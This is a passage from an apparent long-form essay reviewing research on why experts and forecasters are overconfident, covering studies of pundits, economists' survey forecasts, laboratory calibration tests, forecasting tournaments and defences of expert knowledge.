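Sites that select their contributors seem to do better. Kakhbod and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chukwuma Dim, who estimated that 56% of contributors to Seeking Alpha, which has editorial standards, could predict returns. A 2020 study estimated 94% for professional analysts. The comparison with StockTwits is rough because Dim used a different statistical model, which Kakhbod and colleagues think would misclassify many StockTwits users. Another study found that StockTwits users outperformed Seeking Alpha's. Even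 so, the figures suggest that poor advice does well where popularity is the only filter.

None of this requires dishonesty. The stock pickers with negative skill may have believed their own advice, and Kakhbod and colleagues list biased beliefs, overconfidence and the wish for attention as possible causes. If audiences prefer forecasters who speak often and sound cheerful and sure, the best-known ones will be overconfident even if fame doesn't change anyone's views. This selection could also explain why the most prominent of Tetlock's experts were less accurate.

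These findings fit the idea that audiences mistake confidence for competence, but they do not prove it. Someone who posts constantly may look like an expert, as Kakhbod and colleagues note, or may just be easier to find. Investors may also enjoy hearing that a share they own will rise, whoever says so. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to vary only the forecaster's confidence.

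### What clients pay for

Forecasters can get much of the benefit of a bold call without the risk by leaving out the date. If recessions occur in 12% of years, a prediction of a recession next year will usually fail, but an undated prediction has about a 72% chance of coming true within ten years. If no recession comes in that time, the forecaster can still decline to admit a failure, as the critics who wrote to Bernanke in 2010 did.

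Clients often pay for such forecasts anyway. As a young statistician in the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless and warned his superiors. According to Gardner and Tetlock, he was told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, a response to their essay, the economist Robin Hanson argues that this makes sense given what clients are really buying. He had tried to sell companies internal prediction markets, where employees bet on things like sales and completion dates. The companies usually accepted that the markets were cheap and more accurate but still weren't interested. He had also heard that a large media company had dropped a project to collect pundits' records because readers did not care.

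According to Hanson, people read pundits for entertainment, for something to discuss with friends and to feel associated with someone impressive. Hedgehogs, the pundits with one big idea, suit these purposes well because they are easy to understand and classify. Academics gain more from showing that they have mastered difficult methods than from being right.

Managers may dislike accurate forecasts. A team works hardest when it thinks a deadline is possible but not certain, and an honest estimate could reduce that effort. If a project fails after respected colleagues put their doubts on record, it is also easier to blame the person in charge. Companies may prefer overconfident managers because they promise too much and then push their teams harder to catch up. A forecast that a project will finish by June may therefore be useful as a target even if it is inaccurate.

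Hanson's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and because he sells prediction markets, he has an interest in explaining why companies turn them down. His argument also fits investors less well than television viewers, who lose nothing when an entertaining pundit is wrong. Investors who buy shares on bad advice lose money. The StockTwits users who followed the worst stock pickers could have lost money this way, so entertainment alone is a less satisfying explanation for their choices.

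Hanson proposes reviving respect for betting. Two people who bet on a disagreement have to define it clearly enough to settle later, and the payment leaves a record of who was right. He would legalize such bets and make it shameful to refuse one. He adds that records achieve little unless people think less of those with bad ones. Evidence from StockTwits supports this, since every post there is public and the worst stock pickers still had the most followers.

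## Fourth explanation: the tests make experts look worse than they are

Whether experts appear overconfident can depend on what researchers ask them. Defenders of experts argue that researchers have chosen their questions, and made several other choices, in ways that hide what experts know.

### Contested questions

Caplan thinks that Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* may be the best book ever written on political psychology, but that it underrates experts. Each of Tetlock's questions had to pass what he called the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan argued on Econlib that a question is dumb if a typical expert finds the answer obvious, so the test removed the questions on which experts agree.

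He extended the argument in a 2007 essay, summarised in his Bet On It blog post *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*. He says the questions were too hard for the experts and too easy for the chimp, Tetlock's image for giving every outcome an equal chance. The chimp also benefited because the questions offered only sensible answers. As Collins remarks, growth of a million per cent was not an option, so the chimp never wasted any probability on it.

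Suppose, as an invented example, that experts score 0.21 on contested questions and a simple rule scores 0.20. If the test also included an equal number of easy questions, such as whether Switzerland will still be a democracy next year, both would score almost zero on those, and their averages would fall by about half.

| Forecaster | Brier score, contested questions only | Brier score, easy questions added |
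|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Experts | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| Simple rule | 0.200 | 0.100 |

The experts' error falls from just below the chimp's to less than half of it, but they still do worse than the rule. Easy questions would also make the experts look less overconfident. About 27% of the events they called certain did not happen, but the figure would have been about 14% if they had also been certain of an equal number of events that all happened. Caplan is therefore right that Tetlock measured overconfidence only on controversial questions.

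Tetlock has defended a similar filter in the tournaments he later entered for US intelligence agencies, where the organizers chose events that seemed to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that a question cannot separate good forecasters from bad ones if everyone gets it right or no one can do better than guess. Clients also have little reason to pay for answers that every expert finds obvious.

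Difficult questions do not necessarily make forecasters very overconfident. The tournament volunteers whom Moore, Swift and colleagues studied answered such questions and were only slightly overconfident, but they also had more practice than Tetlock's original experts.

The filter may also make forecasters look better than they are, because it removes rare disasters. Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, and his co-authors have criticised the tournaments for this. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much their methods can improve forecasts of such events.

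Caplan also worried that demagogues would use the book to dismiss experts altogether, and he wanted it to stress that laymen are far worse. Tetlock shares this worry, and said in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* that citing his book as a reason to ignore experts on Brexit was "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

### Trick questions in the laboratory

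Psychologists have made a similar objection to laboratory studies of overconfidence, many of which use general-knowledge questions. People answer these questions using clues that usually work. For example, colder cities are usually further north, so most people think New York is further north than Rome, but it is slightly further south. Quiz-setters like surprising questions, so their quizzes contain too many exceptions. Someone who is 80% sure because a clue works 80% of the time will look overconfident on a quiz where it works only 60% of the time.

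In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting tested whether the choice of questions makes people look overconfident. On an ordinary set of general-knowledge questions, people's confidence was about 14 percentage points higher than their accuracy. When the same kind of people compared the populations of randomly chosen West German cities, the gap disappeared. In 1994 Peter Juslin likewise found much less overconfidence on questions drawn at random than on questions that people had picked for a quiz.

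Later tests gave mixed results. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) asked people to compare randomly paired American states. When asked which state had the higher high-school graduation rate, people were right about half the time but about two-thirds confident. In 2000, Juslin and two colleagues reviewed the research and found that overconfidence averaged close to zero in studies that sampled questions representatively, and about nine percentage points in the others.

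The type of answer people are asked to give explains some of the disagreement. In 1999 Joshua Klayman, Jack Soll and two colleagues, also using randomly drawn questions, found little overall overconfidence when people chose between two answers, but a great deal when they gave ranges. Quiz-setters' preference for questions with surprising answers therefore cannot explain why ranges are too narrow.

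Selecting surprising cases cannot explain the record of economists or finance chiefs either, because their surveys cover the same things every quarter, such as growth, inflation or the stock market's return.

### Confidence that wobbles

Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when his experts were 90% confident an event would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. Overconfidence can produce this pattern, but so can random error, as Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994.

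Suppose a forecaster states 50%, 70% or 90% confidence at random, each equally often, and is right 70% of the time whichever number he states.

| Stated confidence | Share of his forecasts | How often he is right | Apparent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One third | 70% | 20 points too cautious |
| 70% | One third | 70% | None |
| 90% | One third | 70% | 20 points too sure |
| Average: 70% | All | 70% | None |

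A researcher who looks only at an expert's 90% forecasts will conclude that he is badly overconfident, but she has selected the occasions when random variation pushed his confidence up. The problem is worst at the end of the scale, because random variation cannot have pulled a forecast of 100% down from something higher. Some of the failures among Tetlock's "sure things" could have arisen this way. Erev and his co-authors also showed that the same judgments can look underconfident if researchers group them by how often the events happened.

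The wobble still makes this forecaster less accurate. His expected Brier score is 0.237, compared with 0.21 if he always said 70%, and his clients cannot rely on him when he says 90%. According to the judgment explanation, this kind of inconsistency causes much of experts' inaccuracy.

However, errors that raise confidence as often as they lower it cancel out in the average. If a forecaster is right 70% of the time but averages 85% confidence, his errors must raise his confidence on average, which is overconfidence. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy over all forecasts therefore avoids most of the problem.

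Noise does inflate some averages. Suppose an economist thinks an event is a toss-up, but the probability she states varies between 30%, 50% and 70%. A researcher who records her confidence in whichever outcome she favours will record 70%, 50% and 70%, an average of 63%, although she is right only half the time. The study that found economists 53% confident and 23% accurate used the range each economist thought most likely, so noise may explain part of that gap.

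Noise cannot explain the finance chiefs' ranges for the stock market, which were on average about a third as wide as past returns would justify. Random errors would have left the average width about right. Even if those errors had given a third of the ranges no width, a third the right width and a third twice the right width, the ranges would have contained the result about 60% of the time, assuming returns follow a bell curve. The finance chiefs' ranges contained it 36% of the time.

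### How most people can be right to feel above average

Overplacement, the mistaken belief that one is better than others, is harder to prove than it seems. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra (2011) showed that most people in a group can reasonably think they are in its better half, even though only half of them can be.

Suppose half of all drivers are good and never have accidents, while the other half have a 40% chance of an accident in their first few years. Drivers don't know at the start which group they are in. After those years, 80% of drivers have had no accident. Each of them can work out that their chance of being a good driver is 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. In a survey, 80% of drivers would say they are probably in the better half, yet everyone would have reasoned correctly.

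If drivers are rational, their estimates of their chance of being good must still average 50%. They do here, because the other 20% know that they are bad drivers and 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. An average well above 50% would be evidence of real overplacement. Benoît, Dubra and Don Moore ran stricter tests of this kind with easy quizzes in 2015 and found that people did overplace themselves.

Rational updating cannot explain overprecision, such as economists' overly narrow ranges for growth. The accident-free drivers are perfectly calibrated, because they give themselves a 62.5% chance of being good and 62.5% of them are. The argument also does not apply to Tetlock's experts, who were judged against events and simple rules, not against their opinions of one another.

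### Knowing what would happen if

The knowledge Caplan especially wants to defend is mostly about what would happen if a policy were adopted. When economists criticise protectionism, for example, they are predicting what a tariff would do, not whether a government will impose one.

In a reply to Gardner and Tetlock, the finance economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs by distinguishing between unconditional and conditional forecasts. Tetlock had asked for unconditional forecasts, such as whether unemployment will rise. Most economists spend their time on conditional ones, such as how much a trillion-dollar stimulus would add to output. Cochrane compares asking a typical economist about next quarter's unemployment to asking a physicist who studies tornadoes whether it will rain at the weekend.

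Predicting what will happen takes different knowledge from predicting what a policy would do. The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates helps predict recessions, but a government would not prevent a recession by changing the gap. Cochrane writes that "forcing the weather forecaster to lie will not produce a sunny weekend."

Cochrane argues that the hedgehog's habits, such as relying on one theory and ignoring distracting detail, are useful in conditional forecasting. His main example is Milton Friedman, who used simple reasoning in a 1968 lecture to predict that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. The stagflation of the 1970s proved Friedman right. Cochrane adds that economists usually know the direction of a policy's effect much better than its size.

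Friedman is only one hedgehog, and Cochrane chose him with hindsight. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock reply that anyone can find such examples, and that hedgehogs do badly when someone scores their forecasts. They agree that Cochrane's idea is worth testing but think a fair test would be very difficult. Governments seldom adopt exactly the policy an expert had in mind, so an expert who is wrong can say that the conditions were never met, as many of the experts Tetlock studied did.

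They also point out that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler event that includes it. For example, people may think a dam collapse that causes mass drowning in California is more likely than mass drowning there from any cause. This is a weaker reply to Cochrane, because he wants to know what would happen if the dam collapsed, not how likely the whole story is.

Buturovic takes a harder line in *Putting political experts to the test*. Researchers struggle to tell what a policy did even after it has run its course, Buturovic argues, and experts fail even at simpler tasks, such as predicting whether growth will fall within a broad range. These failures are a reason to doubt experts' claims about cause and effect, but not a decisive one, because a doctor can know that smoking causes lung cancer without knowing which of her patients will get it. The doctor, however, can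 rely on comparisons of very large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and an expert on sanctions or coups rarely has evidence like that.

Hanson suggests scoring conditional forecasts only when their conditions come true. This would take many more forecasts. If each condition has a one-in-five chance of being met, a test that needs 400 scored forecasts would have to collect about 2,000. A forecaster could also score well without understanding causes. Governments tend to pass stimulus packages in slumps, so a forecaster could correctly predict weak growth after a stimulus without knowing what the stimulus did.

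### Supplying facts, dissent and alarms

Experts may also be useful as sources of facts rather than as forecasters. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist, describes expertise as an unusual accumulation of facts and is not surprised that it gives experts no special ability to foresee events. He asks them only about the present, including who wants to influence a decision, what they want and how much power they have. A model based on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, then makes the prediction. This is close to Dawes's view that people should choose the facts and a formula should combine them.

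Bueno de Mesquita says that, according to the CIA and others, such methods are right about 90% of the time. That figure means little without a baseline. Gardner and Tetlock want to see whether the model beats the average forecast of the experts who supply its facts.

Experts can also make other people think harder. Tschoegl and Armstrong cite experiments in which people who sincerely argued for an unpopular view made others think more about opposing arguments than people who only played devil's advocate did. Clients ignore a forecaster who says, "I don't think this is really likely but you should think about it." A hedgehog who sincerely overstates an unlikely danger may therefore help a client prepare for it, if the client also hears other forecasters.

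Some clients may accept extra false alarms in order to catch more of the big surprises, and Gardner and Tetlock find this defence of hedgehogs more plausible than Cochrane's. Researchers can check whether the extra false alarms reflect only this preference by comparing forecasters who catch the same share of events. In an illustration by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, a skilled forecaster who catches half of the events raises a false alarm in 16% of the cases where no event happens, while an ordinary forecaster who catches half does so in 31%. A hedgehog who was merely cautious would do as well as a fox on this comparison. Tetlock's hedgehogs were worse than foxes at discrimination, so caution alone doesn't explain their false alarms.

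### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some forecasts change the events they describe. If a regulator warns that a bank will probably fail and the government rescues it, the warning will look wrong because it prompted the rescue. A warning can also cause the event it predicts, since depositors who expect a run on their bank tomorrow will withdraw their money today. Cochrane thinks such reactions make human affairs uniquely hard to forecast.

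A careful forecaster can allow for them. Suppose the regulator thinks the bank has a 60% chance of failing without a rescue and a 5% chance with one, and that a rescue is 70% likely. The overall chance of failure is then about 22%. If she announces only "60%" and the bank is rescued and survives, her Brier score will be 0.36. If she publishes both conditional figures, researchers can use the 5%, and her score will be close to zero.

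This defence helps experts less than it seems to. Tetlock's experts answered anonymously for a research project, so their forecasts are very unlikely to have affected events. The IMF's forecasts could have, but a warning that prevents a recession counts as a false alarm, and a year ahead the IMF missed about ten times as many recessions as it falsely predicted.

### Overconfidence on fair questions

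*Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that avoid most of these objections. In one, 594 people recruited online answered questions such as how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to commute. They spread their probabilities across several ranges and earned a bonus for accuracy. A computer picked the cities at random, so nobody could choose tricky ones, and the true distributions came from official data.

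The researchers added up the probability each person gave to the range they thought most likely, then to their two most likely ranges, and so on, and compared these totals with the share of cases that fell in those ranges. Confidence was about 10 percentage points too high on average. Noise could have contributed, since a range may have ranked as someone's most likely partly because random error raised the probability they gave it.

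Another experiment, with 960 people who had passed a maths test, reduces that worry. Half of them first chose which of five ranges was the most common, and then separately estimated the chance that a random case would fall in it. Their average estimate was 41%, but the true figure was 28%. The other half estimated what share of cases fell in the most common range, whichever one it was. Their answer was 42%, and the true figure was 41%.

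People therefore had a good idea of how much commuting times, incomes and temperatures vary, but they did not allow for the chance that they had picked the wrong range. Suppose someone thinks the most common range contains 40% of commuters and the other four 15% each, and that she has a 60% chance of having picked the most common one. Her estimate for the range she picked should be 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15%, or 30%, but most participants in effect said 40%.

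Participants took some account of their ignorance. When the researchers asked how sure they were of having picked the right range, those who were "not at all confident" gave lower probabilities, which were well calibrated. But those who were "extremely confident" gave probabilities about 15 points higher than equally confident people in the other group gave for the most common range. Confidence can't justify this gap, because even someone who has certainly picked the right range has a chance of being correct equal only to the share of cases in it.

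Soll and colleagues studied members of the public playing for small bonuses, and leave open whether specialists make the same mistake. The finance chiefs seem to have made a bigger mistake, because the public's answers were at least roughly as spread out as the real data.

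## Do forecasters believe the forecasts they publish?

An economist who predicts growth of 4% may expect 4%, or she may expect 3% and want to be noticed. Under the judgment explanation, most bad forecasts are sincere mistakes, whereas under the incentive explanation many are deliberate. The difference matters for improving forecasts, because practice might help an economist who is mistaken but would do little for one who publishes a number she doesn't believe.

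Researchers can't observe what a forecaster privately expects, so they look for situations in which calculated forecasts and sincere errors would lead to different results. If a forecaster publishes forecasts she doesn't believe, they should change when they become anonymous, when she changes jobs or becomes established, and when accuracy is rewarded. If her errors are sincere, they should also appear in her private forecasts.

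### Age, employers and publicity

Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* examined *Business Week*'s year-end surveys, which published names, and found that economists moved away from the consensus as they gained experience. Among 118 economists between 1971 and 1992, growth forecasts were a further 0.22 percentage points from the consensus for every extra ten years of experience, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). That is a noticeable difference when growth is often only 2% or 3%, and it made the forecasts less accurate. Forecasters who cared only about accuracy would have no obvious reason to move away from the consensus as they got older.

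The drift does not prove that the forecasts are strategic, since experienced economists may sincerely trust their own views more. Better evidence comes from 11 economists who founded consulting firms under their own names during those years. They began to stray much further from the consensus, while economists who stayed with one employer changed little. Lamont attributes this to owners wanting publicity more than employees do. The move changed the founders' rewards but presumably not their knowledge of the economy. Still, 11 people is a small group, and some may have started firms because they had become surer of their own judgment.

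Other surveys only partly support Lamont's findings. A Philadelphia Fed working paper, *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), repeated Lamont's test on the bank's own survey and contradicted his result. That survey does not reveal who made which forecast, but anonymity alone does not seem to explain the difference. *The Wall Street Journal* prints forecasters' names and employers, and Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, found no effect of age in its survey either. They did find that independent forecasters made more radical predictions of interest rates and the yen between 1982 and 2002 than those at financial institutions. They also cite a 2003 study of the anonymous Livingston Survey by Pons-Novell, who found differences between types of employer but no effect of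 age.

| Survey | Shows who made each forecast? | Does distance from the consensus depend on the employer? | Does it grow with age or experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blue Chip* | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| *Business Week* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Livingston Survey | No | Yes | No |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | No | Not tested | No |

A forecaster's employer mattered in all four surveys where researchers checked, as the incentive explanation predicts, but the drift with age appeared in only one. The Livingston result is hard for both sides to explain, because respondents to that survey gain no publicity from their answers. They may have submitted forecasts they had already published elsewhere, or economists with unusual views may be more likely to work for themselves.

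### Copying the best forecasters

When a forecaster revises the same prediction several times, clients can judge her by the revisions before anyone knows the outcome. Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why are professional forecasters biased?*, showed that a rational forecaster would therefore compromise between making her forecasts accurate and making them look like those of an able forecaster.

Ehrbeck and Waldmann found evidence against the idea that weaker forecasters bias their forecasts to pass for better ones. If they did, their biases would lean towards the habits of the most accurate forecasters. For example, if the best made small, steady revisions, the weaker ones would revise too little. The biases instead leaned towards the habits of the forecasters with the largest errors, which nobody trying to look accurate would copy. Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their strategic models and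 concluded that psychological explanations fitted the evidence better.

Their result is evidence against imitation, but not against every kind of strategic forecasting. The founders in Lamont's sample wanted attention, and a forecaster who makes radical predictions to get it will also appear to be among the less accurate.

### Revising too far

Later studies focused on how much forecasters revise when news arrives. A forecaster who uses news properly will sometimes revise too much and sometimes too little, but her revisions will not predict her errors. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, tested this on 5,480 one-year inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, made between 1970 and 2020. When an economist raised her forecast by one point, inflation came in about 0.2 points below the new figure on average, so she should have raised it by only 0.8. Economists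 call this over-revision. It accounts for only about 2% of the variation in forecasters' errors, and most of the variation comes from things nobody foresaw.

Individual economists can overreact to new information even when the consensus reacts too slowly, as it does to recessions. Broer and Kohlhas found that the consensus was also slow on inflation. When the average forecast rose by one point, inflation came in about 1.1 points above it. This can happen because each economist has her own incomplete information, which she is right to discount, though she discounts it too little. Averaging cancels much of the noise in everyone's information, so the consensus should move much further than any one economist's information would justify.

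Over-revision alone cannot show whether a forecaster is sincere. The economist in the earlier example has public information that points to growth of 2% and equally reliable research of her own that points to 4%. The best estimate from the two is 3%, but she publishes 3.25%. She has moved 1.25 points from the public figure when only one point was justified, which is over-revision of the size Broer and Kohlhas measured. She may overrate her research, treating it as about two-thirds more reliable than the public information. Or she may believe 3% but choose the higher figure because fewer rivals will publish it, as in the contests where only the winner gets a prize. Broer and Kohlhas show that the contest model, Ehrbeck and Waldmann's model and ordinary overconfidence all predict over-revision. Random slips would also produce it, since a slip creates both a revision and an error.

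Broer and Kohlhas found that economists gave too much weight to the previous consensus and to recent inflation, and too little to changes in the exchange rate and the unemployment rate. The probability of getting such a pattern by chance was below one in a thousand. Neither a desire to stand out nor simple overconfidence in one's own research explains this misuse of public information. In the standard models, an economist who wants to stand out has a reason to exaggerate what only she knows, but she still uses public figures properly. Simple overconfidence leads to the same prediction about public figures.

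They therefore propose that economists overrate their own information and believe it is better than other people's. Most publicly available figures reflect what other people know and do, so someone who underrates other people will misread those figures, sometimes reacting too much and sometimes too little. Some direct evidence supports the first part. Ranges calculated from the economists' own probabilities should have contained inflation 95% of the time, but contained it only 72% to 85% of the time, depending on the method. Support for the second part comes from company managers in New Zealand, whose answers implied that they thought their inflation forecasts were 45% more accurate than other managers'.

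This counts against the simplest strategic models, although Broer and Kohlhas accept that a more elaborate one might fit. They also found that forecasters at financial firms and those elsewhere both over-revised by 0.38 points for every point of revision. This is hard to explain as a bid for attention, because publicity is worth more to some employers than to others and one would expect the two groups to differ. However, forecasters of euro-area growth revised too little.

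### Public news and private research

Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, separate public from private information. The Philadelphia Fed's form prints the latest official figures beside the boxes where economists enter their forecasts, so the figures are hard to miss. The same economists had forecast those figures three months earlier. The gap between an economist's old forecast and the official figure is the public news she has received. If she expected unemployment of 4.0% and the form shows 4.3%, her news is 0.3 percentage points.

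Adam and colleagues studied economists' forecasts of 14 variables, including growth, inflation, house-building and interest rates. They split each revision into a part due to public news, a part due to the economist's earlier beliefs, and a remainder, which they treat as private information. Economists reacted too strongly to the remainder for the vast majority of variables, stuck too closely to their earlier beliefs for every variable, and reacted too weakly to public news for most.

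Overrating one's own research can produce all three patterns. An economist who does this will overreact to her new research. Her earlier beliefs rest partly on older research, so she will overrate those too and give public news too little weight. Adam and colleagues estimate that forecasters underestimate the typical size of the errors in their private information by a factor of two to five. Because reliability depends on the square of the error, even a factor of two means they treat their research as four times as reliable as it is.

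The remainder could have been something other than private information, such as a delayed reaction to old news, so they tested it. If it contains private research, averaging it across economists should cancel some of the noise. Replacing each economist's remainder with the average did make the forecasts more accurate, and keeping only the part unique to that economist made them less accurate.

Adam and colleagues name sincere overconfidence and the wish to stand out as possible reasons why economists rely too much on private information. Despite their paper's title, they do not claim to know the actual reason. Their study shows which information economists misuse, but the results could look the same if economists exaggerated their research on purpose.

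### What forecasters do in private

All this over-revision happened in a survey that names many of its members but never reveals who made which forecast. The anonymity is evidence of sincerity, since a forecaster gains no fame from an anonymous answer, but it isn't conclusive. Many members also publish forecasts under their own names, and sending the Philadelphia Fed the same figure is easier than preparing a separate, honest one. If they do, any exaggeration in the public forecast would appear in the survey too.

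Copying is less of a concern with probability forecasts. The best-known surveys mostly report single figures, so economists who assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes for the Philadelphia Fed usually have no published probabilities to copy. Their answers are still badly overconfident.

*Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited* (Clements, 2025) compared the single figures and the probabilities that the same economists gave for the same year. Someone who gives a 60% chance to inflation of 2.0–2.5% and a 40% chance to 2.5–3.0% must expect an average of between 2.2% and 2.7%, so a single figure of 3% would contradict those probabilities. Economists do contradict themselves in this way. If they exaggerated their single figures for publicity but gave honest probabilities, which few people look at, the probabilities should be more accurate. Clements found that when the two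 conflicted, the probabilities were generally less accurate.

Paying for accuracy does not remove the error either, as Soll and colleagues found when they offered members of the public bonuses.

Economists in anonymous surveys therefore probably believe what they write, at least when they say how sure they are. Some, mostly those who work for themselves, may choose their single-figure forecasts partly to attract attention. But the type of employer explained little of how far *Blue Chip* forecasts strayed from the consensus, so much of the disagreement may be sincere.

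Experiments could give a firmer answer, because they avoid the problem that forecasters choose their employers. *Determinants of Professional Forecasting* (Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) describes an experiment that gives German financial market experts information about their peers' growth forecasts. An expert who then moved towards the others might be learning from them, but a move away would be harder to explain except by a wish to stand out.

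### Points that arrive early

Even rewards for accuracy can distort forecasts. The forecasting website Metaculus awards points as soon as a question is settled. Some questions are settled on a fixed date, such as whether Apple would announce a headset at its 2023 conference. Others can be settled early, but only in one direction. For example, whether Ukraine would sever the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024 could be settled as "yes" on any day, but as "no" only at the deadline.

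Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that an impatient forecaster should exaggerate the chance of a "yes" on the second kind of question. If the event happens, a high forecast earns points soon, and if it doesn't, the penalty comes much later. In the simplest case, she does best by multiplying the odds she believes by the ratio of how much she values points now to how much she values them at the deadline. If she values points now 10% more and believes the chance is 50%, she should forecast about 52%.

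Hoga and Lehmann compared forecasts from 202 people who had answered many questions of two types: 775 with a fixed date and 798 that could be settled early, but only by a "yes". When forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23% of the time if the date was fixed and 17% of the time if it could come early. The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster only with himself and balanced the topics. For events that happen 70% of the time, the typical forecast was about 70% when the date was fixed and 79% when the event could come early.

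This may help explain why forecasting platforms overestimate the chances of military conflict, which can break out at any time, but not the chances of election results.

Hoga and Lehmann believe the forecasters were responding to the rewards, but they accept that a bias about events without a fixed date would produce the same pattern. Their main argument against such a bias is that when a question asked whether something would *not* happen, forecasts were too low instead of too high. That rules out a general habit of giving high numbers, but not a sincere belief that things change faster than they do. Someone with that belief would overestimate the chance of a change and underestimate the chance that nothing changes.

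The size of the effect also suggests sincere error. A forecaster who believed 70% would publish 79% only if they valued early points about 60% more than points at the deadline. Half of the forecasts were made 118 days or less before the deadline, and the points mostly brought only reputation. Some forecasters may be that impatient, but impatience probably explains only part of the gap.

### Television pundits

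There is much less evidence about pundits. Researchers can test economists because economists forecast the same figures every quarter and the surveys record every answer. Pundits choose their own subjects and seldom give a probability, so there is usually no number to compare with what they privately believe.

Tetlock's study comes closest to testing what forecasters believe in private. His experts answered anonymously, and those with the highest media profiles still tended to be less accurate, which suggests that well-known experts believe much of what they say in public. But Tetlock did not compare each expert's answers with what that expert said on television at the time, so his results cannot show how much they exaggerated there.

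Pundits have stronger reasons to exaggerate than economists filling in a form. Lamont said of economic forecasters, "You could be a bad forecaster but still be a very popular guy", and that must be at least as true of pundits, whose job is to hold an audience. Hoga and Lehmann point out that a public intellectual whose prediction quickly comes true looks insightful without any formal scoring. This favours predictions of a crash or a war, which can come true next week, over predictions that nothing will happen, which take years to earn any credit. These incentives are good reasons to suspect that pundits exaggerate deliberately, but they are not evidence of it, and television producers could fill their programmes with people who are sincerely overconfident.

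A direct test would be to ask pundits, right after a broadcast, to bet their own money on the forecasts they had just made. A pundit who called a recession certain but refused to bet on it at worse than even odds would have been exaggerating.

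## How much does subject knowledge improve forecasts?

How much subject knowledge improves forecasts depends on who the specialists are compared with. Tetlock's specialists forecast little better in their own fields than experts from other fields did, but far better than undergraduates.

Subject specialists can beat the public's forecasts more easily than those of any other group. Superforecasters, whom researchers selected for top accuracy in scored tournaments, are much harder to beat because they know more about forecasting, though less about the subject. A specialist can beat the public, tie with the superforecasters and still do worse than a simple rule such as always predicting "no change", which takes no effort to apply.

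Few studies compare specialists with skilled generalists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of this research, reports that in the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The review also corrects the popular claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. The winner in that comparison was the best method of combining many people's forecasts, and part of its lead came from the method rather than the forecasters.

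### A tournament about catastrophes

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the fullest recent test. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because it also wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The institute published the first results in September 2025 and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

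Specialists answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups, excluding the public, was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could easily have been due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly equivalent to the 3rd percentile.

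Individual participants did not beat a forecast of "no change" or a rule that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly.

A rule that always predicts no change can look better than it is when the events being forecast are unlikely. Suppose that ten independent disasters each have a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 5% every time will beat the rule in the long run, but there is a 60% chance that none of the ten happens, and then the rule gets a perfect score and she does not. Thirty-eight questions are too few to correct for this. This is a weaker excuse for poor forecasts of slow-moving quantities, because participants could have continued the trend themselves.

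Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between specialists and superforecasters. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than a forecast of no change, but no evidence that it was more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's near-term questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The organizers had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose fears about the long term to trust.

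### Social scientists on their own subjects

Catastrophes are a difficult test of expertise because few people have studied one that happened. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) tested researchers on more familiar subjects. In two tournaments during the first year of the pandemic, teams of scientists predicted how 12 measures of American society would change each month, including life satisfaction, political polarization, support for each party and racial bias. The first tournament drew 86 teams and the second, six months later, drew 120. Every team received more than three years of past data, as did 802 members of the public who made forecasts at the time of the first tournament.

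The scientists were no more accurate overall than the public, though they did significantly better on four of the 12 measures: life satisfaction, polarization and two measures of whether people associate careers with men. Their forecasts were also compared with three simple models, based on the past average, a random walk (similar to predicting no change) and a straight trend line. In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three models on only one measure. In the second, when the data included the early months of the pandemic, they did so on five.

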